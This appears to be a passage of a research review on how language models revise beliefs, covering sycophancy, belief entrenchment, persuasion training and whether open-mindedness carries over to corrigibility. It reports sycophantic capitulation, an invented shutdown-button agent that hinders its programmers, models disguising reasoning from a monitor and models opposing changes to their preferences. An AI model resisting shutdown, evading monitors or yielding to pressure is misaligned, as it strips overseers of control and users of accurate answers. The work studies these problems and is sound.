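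| Mistral-7B | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.62 → 0.20 |

Fine-tuning made every model's groups converge less, but only the Llama and Qwen groups converged less than people did, and only on topics they were trained on. On new topics, all three models' groups still converged more than people did, so at least some of what the models learned was specific to the training topics.

Two people can swap opinions without changing the spread, so the researchers also compared each character's change of opinion with the real person's. For Llama's private opinions on familiar topics, the average difference between the two fell from 1.73 to 0.90 steps on the six-point scale. That is a large improvement, but an error of almost a full step is still considerable when most people's opinions change so little.

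### Why records of discussion taught models to change less

One might expect transcripts of people exchanging views to make a model readier to change its own. These had the opposite effect, because the people in them mostly hold their ground. Chuang and colleagues give an indication of how firmly they do so. They fitted the data to the DeGroot model, a standard formula in which people move part of the way towards those they talk to. For private opinions, the best fit in each round was:

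new opinion = 0.924 × old opinion + 0.076 × partner's public opinion

On this estimate, a person who talks to somebody five steps away moves by less than 0.4 of a step. To predict such people, a model has to learn that they usually reply politely and keep their existing beliefs.

A model trained on revision records learns how often people change their minds as well as how. Merged pull requests nearly always end in an edit, whereas recorded conversations between strangers seldom end in a change of mind. If a developer trains a model on both, the pull requests may push it to revise more often and the conversations less often.

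Real participants tended to move towards their partner's position, and Llama's characters did too, both with and without fine-tuning. Without it they moved too far, and fine-tuning brought them closer to the human pattern. Remembering their starting positions also seems to keep characters from converging too much. When the researchers removed the first private opinion and first public post from the memory of another model, GPT-4o-mini, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.59 instead of 0.32. A similar effect may explain why Bui's coding agents resisted mistaken complaints better when they had written down their claims beforehand.

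The experiment measures how closely the models resemble people, not how well they respond to evidence, so the result shouldn't be read as a gain or a loss in open-mindedness. Participants may often have been right to keep their views, since four minutes with a stranger and no way to look anything up will seldom produce a strong reason to reconsider. But some of the statements were factual, such as the claim that the position of the planets at birth can influence personality, and a model gets a good score for accurately imitating a believer in astrology who ignores a good objection. Researchers could use the transcripts for a better test by rating the arguments each participant heard and checking whether the fine-tuned models shift more in response to good arguments than to bad ones.

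The models were also playing assigned people. The results show that they became better at imitating how Americans behave in a discussion. But a model can imitate a stubborn person without becoming stubborn itself, so the results don't show whether the assistant's own views became firmer. Such training may still affect the model outside the role. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models can acquire beliefs this way, such as that they are worthless or capable. To test whether that happens here, researchers could give the fine-tuned models no character to play, ask for their view on a new question, and then argue with them.

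### Whether people and models find the same arguments convincing

Two studies from 2026 directly tested whether language models respond to arguments as people do, and both found large differences. Training on human responses would change the models less if they already responded that way.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, went back to the ChangeMyView data. They took 3,016 replies that had directly won a delta and paired each with an unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight models then played the original poster and judged, one reply at a time, whether it had changed "their" view. The researchers measured agreement with the real posters using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

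κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half the replies had won a delta, so guessing would agree with the posters 50% of the time. GPT-5.5's kappa of 0.178 means it agreed with them about 59% of the time.

The models made their mistakes in different directions. The reported error rates imply these shares of replies that each model accepted as persuasive:

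| Model and role | Accepted, of replies that won a delta | Accepted, of replies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 as the poster | 38% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as the poster | 57% | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the poster | 84% | 75% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as an observer | 24% | 17% |

The last two rows show Gemini's results on the same replies in two roles. It accepted most of them when playing the poster, but predicted that most would fail to persuade somebody else. All eight models shifted in this direction. The change of role altered how often Gemini accepted an argument far more than it improved its ability to distinguish successful arguments from unsuccessful ones. Testing it in only one role could therefore have made it seem too easy or too hard to persuade, depending on the role.

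Real posters and models both favoured longer replies and replies with links. But posters were more likely to award a delta when a reply used different words from their own post, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the post's wording. This difference matters for open-mindedness because an objection the poster hasn't thought of will usually bring in new vocabulary. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters and 24% of the models on average, although such replies made up 1% of the sample.

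A kappa of 0.178 is less bad than it sounds, because a delta depends on one person's background and mood, and on which replies they happened to read first. Tan and colleagues built a statistical model for the purpose and gave it both replies side by side, and it picked the winner only 65% of the time. Chen, Chen and Li didn't ask other people to predict the deltas, so it isn't clear how much better a human judge would have done.

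Predicting the outcome of a whole conversation is no easier. Freeborn and colleagues gave two Llama models partial discussions and asked how likely the poster was to award a delta. The larger model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.312, worse than always answering 50%. Adjusting the forecasts with a small amount of data improved the score to 0.238, still slightly worse than the reference forecast.

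In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) removed some of the noise by showing people and models the same material. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants read three comments from ChangeMyView, rated their view again on a five-point scale, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then simulated each participant, using that person's first opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographic details, and personality scores.

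For five of the six models, the simulated final opinions showed no significant bias towards either side on average. But the average error for an individual ranged from 0.64 steps for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, usually by a single step, while people tended to keep their opinions but moved further when they changed them. Training data from these people would therefore contain fewer but larger changes of mind than the models now produce.

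The models' rankings of the comments barely correlated with people's. Pohl and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The averages for the six models ranged from −0.04 to 0.02. Some models' answers also depended on the wording of the question. Gemini 3 Flash lowered its support for a basic income by 0.54 steps when the statement it rated favoured one, but by only 0.05 when the statement opposed one. Real participants lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36, a difference that was not significant.

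Pohl and colleagues tested whether this comes from the training that turns a model into an agreeable assistant. They compared versions of the open model OLMo 3 from successive points in its post-training and found no general trend towards better or worse simulation.

The participants also disagreed with one another about the comments. Some ranked a comment first that others ranked last, whereas each model gave much the same ranking whichever person it was playing. At least for questions like these, there may be no single human standard of persuasiveness for a model to learn. A model trained on many people's responses could learn that people find different things persuasive. That would help it imitate them, but it wouldn't settle which arguments should change its own view.

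ChangeMyView helps somewhat with that, because its posters have to explain their deltas. A developer could keep deltas in which the poster names a fact or consideration they had missed, such as the kayaks, and drop those that only thank the challenger for being civil. But many of the forum's topics have no established answer to check against, so the developer would still have to judge whether each fact or consideration justified the change.

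## Telling open-mindedness from giving in

A model that often writes "you're right, I was wrong" may be open to good reasons or merely compliant, and researchers can't tell which by counting its changes of mind. Ideally, they would compare each change with the strength of the evidence for it, but on disputed questions nobody knows exactly how strong the evidence is. Some measures avoid this problem by detecting patterns that good updating would not produce.

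### Whether the starting belief predicts the change

Under Bayes' rule, the belief you expect to hold later, on average, equals the belief you hold now. Suppose a historian is 60% confident that the Harrow Point light opened before 1870 and is about to read the keeper's log. The historian thinks the log is equally likely to raise this confidence to 90% or lower it to 30%:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

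If the historian expected the log to raise the figure on average, that expectation would already be a reason to raise it. A good reasoner's current belief should therefore equal the average of what it expects to believe later, which makes its sequence of beliefs a martingale. Across many questions, the changes in its beliefs should be unrelated to the beliefs it started with.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test. They fit a straight line to a model's beliefs about many claims:

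later belief − starting belief = β₀ + M × starting belief + error

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. This invented example shows how four models might revise their beliefs in the same four claims:

| Starting belief | Entrenched model | Compliant model, contradicted each time | Model that follows mixed evidence | Model that never moves |
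|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Martingale Score** | **0.35** | **−0.70** | **0** | **0** |

The entrenched model's score is calculated by multiplying each starting belief's distance from the average (−0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3) by the change in that belief. The products add up to 0.07, and dividing by the sum of the squared distances, 0.20, gives 0.35. A score far from zero is a sign of bad updating. But a model that ignores all evidence also scores zero, as the last column shows, so a zero score doesn't prove that the updating is good.

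He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, posts from ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and gave a probability after every step. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject had positive scores. These are the scores without special instructions:

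| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

A score of 0.1 means that the gap between a claim that starts at 80% and one that starts at 20% grows by six points at each step of reasoning. Entrenchment was worst on the two subjects that depend most on judgement. DeepSeek R1 was significantly less entrenched than the other models overall. Telling models to be critical of their own opinions barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 without instructions to 0.072. Having a model debate a copy of itself reduced entrenchment overall, but debates scored higher than solitary reasoning in 13 of 18 comparisons on paper decisions.

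On forecasting questions, where predictions can eventually be checked against the outcome, higher scores tended to accompany less accurate predictions. At a score of about 0.04, forecasts were already worse than always answering 50%. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for paper decisions, perhaps because those decisions are noisy.

The study's main weakness is its use of GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o was told to give its own view of the claim after each step, so the score partly measures how the reasoning would sway a reader. Two people each rated about 20 problems and agreed fairly well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they too were judging as readers. A positive score can also occur when the starting belief was too weak and later reasoning rightly strengthened it.

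### Hiding the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that the same model can be both too stubborn and too easily swayed. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave the two options. A second prompt then showed Gemma an answer chosen by the researchers but attributed to another, invented model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%.

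In half of the conditions, the second prompt showed Gemma its first answer. In the other half, the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". A language model's only record of what it said earlier is the text in its prompt, so hiding the answer removes the commitment without changing what the model knows about geography. Any consistent difference between the two sets of conditions must therefore come from seeing the answer. Researchers can't make human volunteers forget an answer this cleanly.

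Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice disagreed with it, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. The researchers also compared Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence that Bayes' rule would give. Positive numbers mean overconfidence:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
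| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

When Gemma saw neither advice nor its own answer, its confidence was almost exactly right. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence by 0.21, although the answer contained no new information. When the answer was hidden, disagreeing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreeing advice had about the right effect.

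For example, suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's odds of being right should fall from 4 to 4 × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 1.7, which is a confidence of 63%, so it should keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.58 times as far, it would drop to 37% and the model would switch.

When the model could see its earlier answer and the advice disagreed with it, these two errors partly cancelled, leaving an overconfidence of only 0.086. In most real conversations, a chatbot can also see what it wrote earlier. Training that removed only the stubbornness could therefore make such a model much more likely to give in.

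The stubbornness also depended on whose answer it was. When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, it changed the answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. This fits Tsui's finding that models correct an error more readily in a user's message than in their own reply. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also less likely to change answers they could see. GPT-4o gave disagreement too much weight too, but the researchers couldn't check this for o1-preview because OpenAI does not reveal its probabilities. All of these models are now old.

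### Belief shifts in long conversations

One piece of advice is a mild test compared with hours of discussion or reading. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two positions, gave them something to do, and then asked again. Some models spent ten rounds debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with a model from another company, or listening to it try to persuade them. Others read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched a political topic online. The researchers also measured behaviour by giving the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a position, such as picking a vegan restaurant. The table shows how often each model switched sides:

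| Model | Debate: statements | Debate: behaviour | Persuasion: statements | Persuasion: behaviour | Reading: statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% | 13.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% | 18.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% | 12.2% |

Persuasion here means arguing from information. Appeals to values, social norms, empathy or prominent people also changed GPT-5's statements in 61–66% of cases. Grok 4, which the researchers tested only on reading and research, switched most often after reading (27.2%).

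GPT-5's 54.7% rate of changing its mind is alarming if the arguments were weak, but the experiment didn't rate their quality. Thoughtful people also change their minds about hard moral dilemmas, though rarely about half of them in one sitting. The gap between statements and behaviour is easier to interpret. A test that only counts statements like "I was wrong" would overstate the shift in GPT-5, which stated more changes than it acted on, and miss some of the shift in Claude, whose behaviour changed more than its statements did.

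A better test would include some conversations with good evidence and some with only pressure. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for long interactions, has a track designed to distinguish belief changes based on evidence from drift under conversational pressure.

### Training models to resist, to accept, or both

If a model gives in too easily, the obvious remedy is to train it to stand firm. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, showed how badly this can go. Two small models discussed trivia questions, and at each turn the researchers generated several possible replies. Some tried to persuade by logic, emotion or credibility, while others were receptive or resistant. The result was a tree of possible conversations. Each reply scored a point if its answer was correct, plus the points of every reply that followed from it:

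score of a reply = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0 + the scores of all replies directly below it

The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. The better reply resisted a wrong answer in some pairs and accepted a right one in others. Persuasion-Balanced Training uses equal numbers of both kinds of pair. For comparison, they also trained models on only one kind.

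The test gave a model a conversation in which it had already taken a position and the other speaker disagreed. Half the time the model was right and should have kept its answer, and half the time it was wrong and should have changed it:

| Model and training | Kept right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, no extra training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
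| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |

Training only to resist left the larger model almost unable to accept a correction. It also didn't help that model keep right answers, partly because the model began refusing to answer in some runs. Training only to accept made the larger model more willing to accept corrections and less able to keep right answers, but barely changed the smaller one. Balanced training improved both abilities in both Llama models. In a third model, Mistral-7B, it raised the share of right answers kept from 25.3% to 53.0%, but lowered the share of wrong answers corrected from 65.6% to 59.2%.

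Balanced training also solved the simpler problem of the model giving in when a user merely doubts its answer. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the original 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. After balanced training, it stayed at about 73%.

However, the trained models may not have learned to weigh arguments. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues predicted with 96% accuracy whether the 8B model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Comparing two answers for plausibility works well in trivia, where a model can often identify the right answer once somebody mentions it. It would fail when good evidence supports a conclusion that the model rates as improbable. Open-mindedness matters most in those cases. The researchers also warn that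 resistance to persuasion could make a model more stubborn and harder to control.

### Sycophancy as updating with the wrong weights

Researchers usually explain sycophancy as approval-seeking. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so training on their ratings teaches models to agree. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that this explanation overemphasizes the user's role. Models revise their answers in response to many kinds of information in a prompt, and on this view sycophancy occurs when that useful process gives too much weight to a user's unsupported assertion.

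The researchers tested four models from 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. Each prompt added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right, and the researchers varied the source of the claim. The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. But a user's unsupported claim influenced them more than the same claim from a neutral third party.

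If the models were seeking the user's approval, they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. The researchers told them either that the user would see it or that only an independent grader would, and this made little difference to how much they agreed. This is good evidence against flattery aimed at a particular listener, but a model that learned to agree by pleasing human raters could keep doing so even when the user can't see the answer. The updating account therefore explains the models' current behavior better than how they acquired it.

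In the paper's comparison of models, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, so Opus looks far better on an ordinary sycophancy test. But Opus also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Half of those suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Instructions that discouraged sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they lowered both rates, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two drops.

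Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model gave in to a user, and estimated how much removing each weight (one of the billions of numbers that training adjusts) would discourage the sycophantic answer:

predicted change in loss = −weight × (rate at which the loss changes with that weight)

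The researchers protected weights that mattered for ordinary answers, then set to zero the 1,000 others that seemed to contribute most to sycophancy. The models gave in to users less often, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and their general abilities barely declined. But they also became less responsive to experts, references and tools, even when those sources were right. When the researchers repeated the search using only cases of updating on reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. By comparison, repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours depend on only some of the same weights.

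In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measure how much of a shift in a model's answer is due to the opinion coming from the user. They ask the model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from a named stranger, and with the same opinion from the user. They measure each shift in log odds, where a move from 50% to 60% is about 0.4. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.398 in total, but 0.323 of that appeared when the opinion came from a stranger. For Llama-3.2-3B, the user accounted for the whole shift. Updating therefore seems to explain the shift much better in some models than in others.

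They also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on those of its own probabilities that agreed best with Bayes' rule, but the model mostly learned to defer to everybody. The shift caused by a stranger rose from about zero to 0.657, and the total shift fell only from 1.161 to 0.776. The extra shift caused by the user fell from 1.163 to 0.120, so judging by that measure alone would make the fix look almost completely successful.

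### Whether training can separate the two

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off by training four small models on four sets of questions. One kind of training taught a model to keep a right answer when the user objected without evidence. Another taught it to correct a wrong answer when given a supporting note, and a third combined both. The effects on Llama-3.1-8B in a fact-checking task, in percentage points, were:

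| Training | Gives up right answers under pressure | Corrects wrong answers given a note |
|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Accept evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 |

Combined training worked here, but it failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 pairings of model and question set. The trade-off also didn't always occur, since training Llama only to resist pressure improved both behaviours on questions about obscure people and works.

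Ma and colleagues also found that all four models used the same evidence less when it was introduced with "I think" instead of "Here is a reference note". Before any training, Qwen3-8B corrected 53.7% of its wrong answers when the evidence came as a reference note and 40.0% when the same words came as the user's opinion. Some discount is reasonable, since "I think" makes a fact sound like a guess. But the models may give too much weight to a user's disagreement without evidence and too little to the evidence a user provides.

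The trade-off may also depend on whether a model has room to think. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the length of the reply they could write before giving a final answer. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens it abandoned 13.6% but corrected 43.2%. Whether the challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

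change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Here a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers the model corrects when challenged, and k the share of right answers it abandons. The challenge raises accuracy when a is below c ÷ (c + k). For the longer replies this break-even point is 76%. Qwen3-4B started at 66%, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A model that started at 90% with the same c and k would have lost accuracy.

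Lee found that when a model gave short replies, the internal signals that preceded its corrections of wrong answers also partly predicted which right answers it would abandon. With full replies, those signals added nothing to what the model's initial confidence predicted. Altering Qwen3-4B's internal states to suppress giving in, tested without any reasoning, reduced giving in from 6.1% to zero but also reduced corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. The link between giving in and useful revision may therefore be strongest when a model has to answer at once. The challenge to the model's answers contained no evidence, so Lee's experiment measures self-correction more than belief updating.

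Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried reinforcement learning without an answer key. A small model, SmolLM3-3B, answered each true-or-false question 64 times after reading a user's opinion. Each time, it also predicted what percentage of people would answer "true". The reward, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, has two parts:

reward = log(actual share giving this answer ÷ predicted share) + score for an accurate prediction

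Suppose a user insists that the Harrow Point light opened in 1868. If 40% of the responses reject this but the group predicted that only 25% would, rejecting it scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47 and agreeing scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22, before adding the score for predictions. Training then makes rejections more likely. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with a large enough group, an honest answer scores higher on average than one that copies the user. An honest answer here is one that matches the model's own belief, which may be false.

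After training, the user's opinion changed 4% of the model's answers instead of 23%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. This is a large improvement for a method that needs no correct answers, although the main test had only 100 questions. But every training prompt contained a user's opinion and none offered evidence worth accepting, so a model could get the same result by learning to ignore users. In one part of their second benchmark, a model gets the best score by repeating its first answer through five rounds of disagreement, whatever the user says. Testing the trained model on Ma and colleagues' supporting notes would show whether it learned to judge what users say or only to resist it.

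### What a training record has to contain

For a model to learn the difference, its training records need cases that look alike except for the evidence. Suppose an assistant has told a user that the Harrow Point light opened in November 1871, because the keeper's log begins then. The record might continue in any of these ways:

| The user's reply | Warranted response |
|---|---|
| "I'm certain it was 1868." | Keep the date and explain what the log shows |
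| "But the builder's contract is from 1868." | Keep the date, because a contract only shows when someone ordered the work |
| "The log's first forty pages are missing." | Say "by November 1871" instead |
| "Here's the harbour master's notice announcing the first lighting, dated March 1870." | Change the date to March 1870 |

Training on all four cases forces the model to read the reply, whose contents it could ignore if it were trained on only the first two or only the last two. The contract is real evidence that doesn't support the user's conclusion, so including it keeps the model from learning to give in whenever someone cites a document. The missing pages should change the model's confidence in its date but not the date itself, and a record of switched answers would leave that change out.

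The correct response should not be predictable from clues other than the evidence. If every good objection in the data is polite and every bad one is rude, the model may learn to respond to tone instead of evidence. The same notice should sometimes come from the user and sometimes from an archive, since Ma and colleagues found that models treat the two differently. Some records should also present the original claim as the model's own earlier answer, because the stubbornness that Kumaran and colleagues measured disappeared when the answer belonged to another model.

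Someone also has to decide which changes of mind were warranted. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues score a reply on whether it reaches the correct answer, so their method would favour a model that gave in to a baseless claim that happened to be true. Shapira and colleagues argue for judging a change by the support available at the time. By that standard, the editor who changed the lighthouse's date to 1868 after finding the contract was right to stop relying on the leaflet, but wrong to treat the contract as proof of the opening date. Applying this standard requires records of what each person knew when they responded, including any checks they had already made. Page histories with cited sources sometimes contain this information, but ChangeMyView threads and code reviews often don't.

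An experiment could test whether such records teach models to change their minds for good reasons. Researchers would train one model on the complete records and another on the same records with the evidence swapped between conversations. Both models would see the same number of changes and refusals, but only the first could learn how these depended on the evidence. If the first model then responded better to new evidence than the second, without giving in more often to pressure alone, the reasons in the records would explain the difference.

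## Whether readiness to revise beliefs carries over to accepting correction

The records just described would teach a model to keep its answer when somebody contradicts it without giving evidence. A developer who orders a model to shut down may not give evidence either, and a corrigible model should shut down anyway. Training a model to revise its beliefs well could therefore make it more corrigible, less corrigible, or neither.

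### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four minimum conditions for a corrigible system. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

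They then show why these conditions are hard to meet, using an agent with a shutdown button. Here is an invented version with numbers. The agent earns 10 points for finishing its task, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. It can leave the button alone, hinder the programmers (which lowers the chance to 10%) or provoke them into pressing it (which raises the chance to 90%). Hindering or provoking them costs a point if the task goes ahead. The agent picks whatever gives the highest expected score:

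expected score = p(pressed) × points for shutting down + p(not pressed) × points for the task

| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hinder | Provoke | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 | Hinders the programmers |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Leaves the button alone |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Provokes them |

Making the two rewards equal works in this simple case, but Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements.

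Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, concentrates on changes that arrive through designated channels. On this definition, a goal is corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid such changes. Hudson's method for building one starts by giving the agent a free way to refuse any update, so that it never pays to disable the button. The agent's reward for each action then becomes:

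reward = what the action would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused updates + a small bonus for accepting them

In the button example, going straight to the task is worth 10 and hindering the programmers is worth 9, whether or not the agent accepts updates. If accepting earns a bonus of 0.1, the best choice is to do the task and accept a shutdown, which is worth 10.1. Hudson reports that the method worked in simple grid worlds. A version written into the prompt also greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down.

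In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility a model's single overriding goal. They ask for "unconditional deference" to a designated person, which includes accepting new goals without resistance. The paper is a research agenda and has no results, but it includes sample training stories. In one, a person tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. They count this as a failure because the agent was pursuing something other than the person's control over it.

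All of these definitions depend on who is asking and what the system does in response. None of them requires the system to agree that the correction is right.

### The argument for transfer

The hopeful argument is that a model learns what is normal from its training text. In page histories and review threads, people have their work corrected every day and usually keep working. A model trained on millions of such cases may treat its own correction as equally ordinary.

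Readiness to revise beliefs carries over to accepting correction only if the model learns a general disposition from the records, and not only how editors write. Post-training must make that disposition part of the assistant's character. The disposition must also extend from claims about subjects such as lighthouses to the model's own goals and continued operation.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) builds on the view that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and post-training ties the assistant to some of them. On this view, if people who take correction well are common in the training data, the assistant may pick up some of their habits.

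There is also some evidence that good dispositions tend to occur together. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, compared the scores of OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on a large set of alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is small but higher than expected by chance. A single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15–21% expected by chance. A model's honesty about its mistakes may therefore help a little in predicting how it will respond to an order to stop, but the single factor leaves most of the variation unexplained. The same researchers list corrigibility among the remaining weaknesses of recent models.

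### Changing a belief and changing a goal

One objection is that an agent can revise its beliefs well and still resist a change to its goal. In the button example, the agent has the same accurate beliefs in every row, and whether it interferes depends only on the reward for shutting down.

Making an agent uncertain about its goal doesn't solve this either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to involve. Its programmers assume they can correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. It would consider evidence on any question its goal raises, but not whether the goal itself is a mistake.

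The best reply is that language models learn many of their habits by imitation, and may not separate beliefs from goals as neatly as this agent does. Some human records also show people changing their goals. The maintainers of a software project may close a pull request because they no longer want the feature, and its author has to drop work that contained no error. Developers who want to teach corrigibility could look for such cases, although filters that keep only merged pull requests currently remove most of them.

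This reply may weaken as models improve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, then how they valued a future in which that preference had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to having their strong preferences reversed. The models are now old, and their stated preferences don't show that they would act to prevent the change. But the results suggest that a distinction between beliefs and protected goals can emerge without anyone designing it.

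### Persuasive arguments and unexplained orders

Another objection is that a model open to every good argument is also open to good arguments against its overseers. Somebody might convince it that the developer is corrupt, or that shutting it down would harm the public.

Part of the answer is that a good reasoner should be suspicious of such arguments. Suppose that 2% of shutdown orders are serious mistakes. The model meets a persuasive argument for disobeying in 80% of those cases, but also in 10% of the others, because manipulators can be persuasive and the model can mislead itself. After hearing one, it should put the chance that the order is a mistake at:

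0.02 × 0.8 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.14

It should therefore usually still obey, but its obedience now depends on its own estimates. If it believed that 20% of orders were mistakes, the figure would rise to 67% by the same argument.

In a safer reply, the model separates its opinion from its actions. It may conclude that its overseers are wrong and tell them so, while leaving them in control. That would satisfy both the condition against deception and the one about shutdown.

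Jagadeesh and colleagues provide some evidence that training can make a model selective about what influences it. They used reinforcement learning to reward fifteen beneficial traits, then tried to steer the trained model with prompts. A prompt that encouraged bad medical advice lowered its average score on five health tests by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for a model given the same amount of ordinary training. A prompt that encouraged careful advice raised both models' average scores by about 0.09. These prompts assigned the model a character and did not argue with it, so the result is only indirectly relevant to persuasion.

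The trained model also kept more of its good behaviour when the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful medical advice. Its score on a set of questions about its goals and behaviour fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. This resistance is useful when later training is malicious, but corrigibility also requires that legitimate later training work, and a mistaken disposition might be just as hard to train away. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn against locking in undesirable characters.

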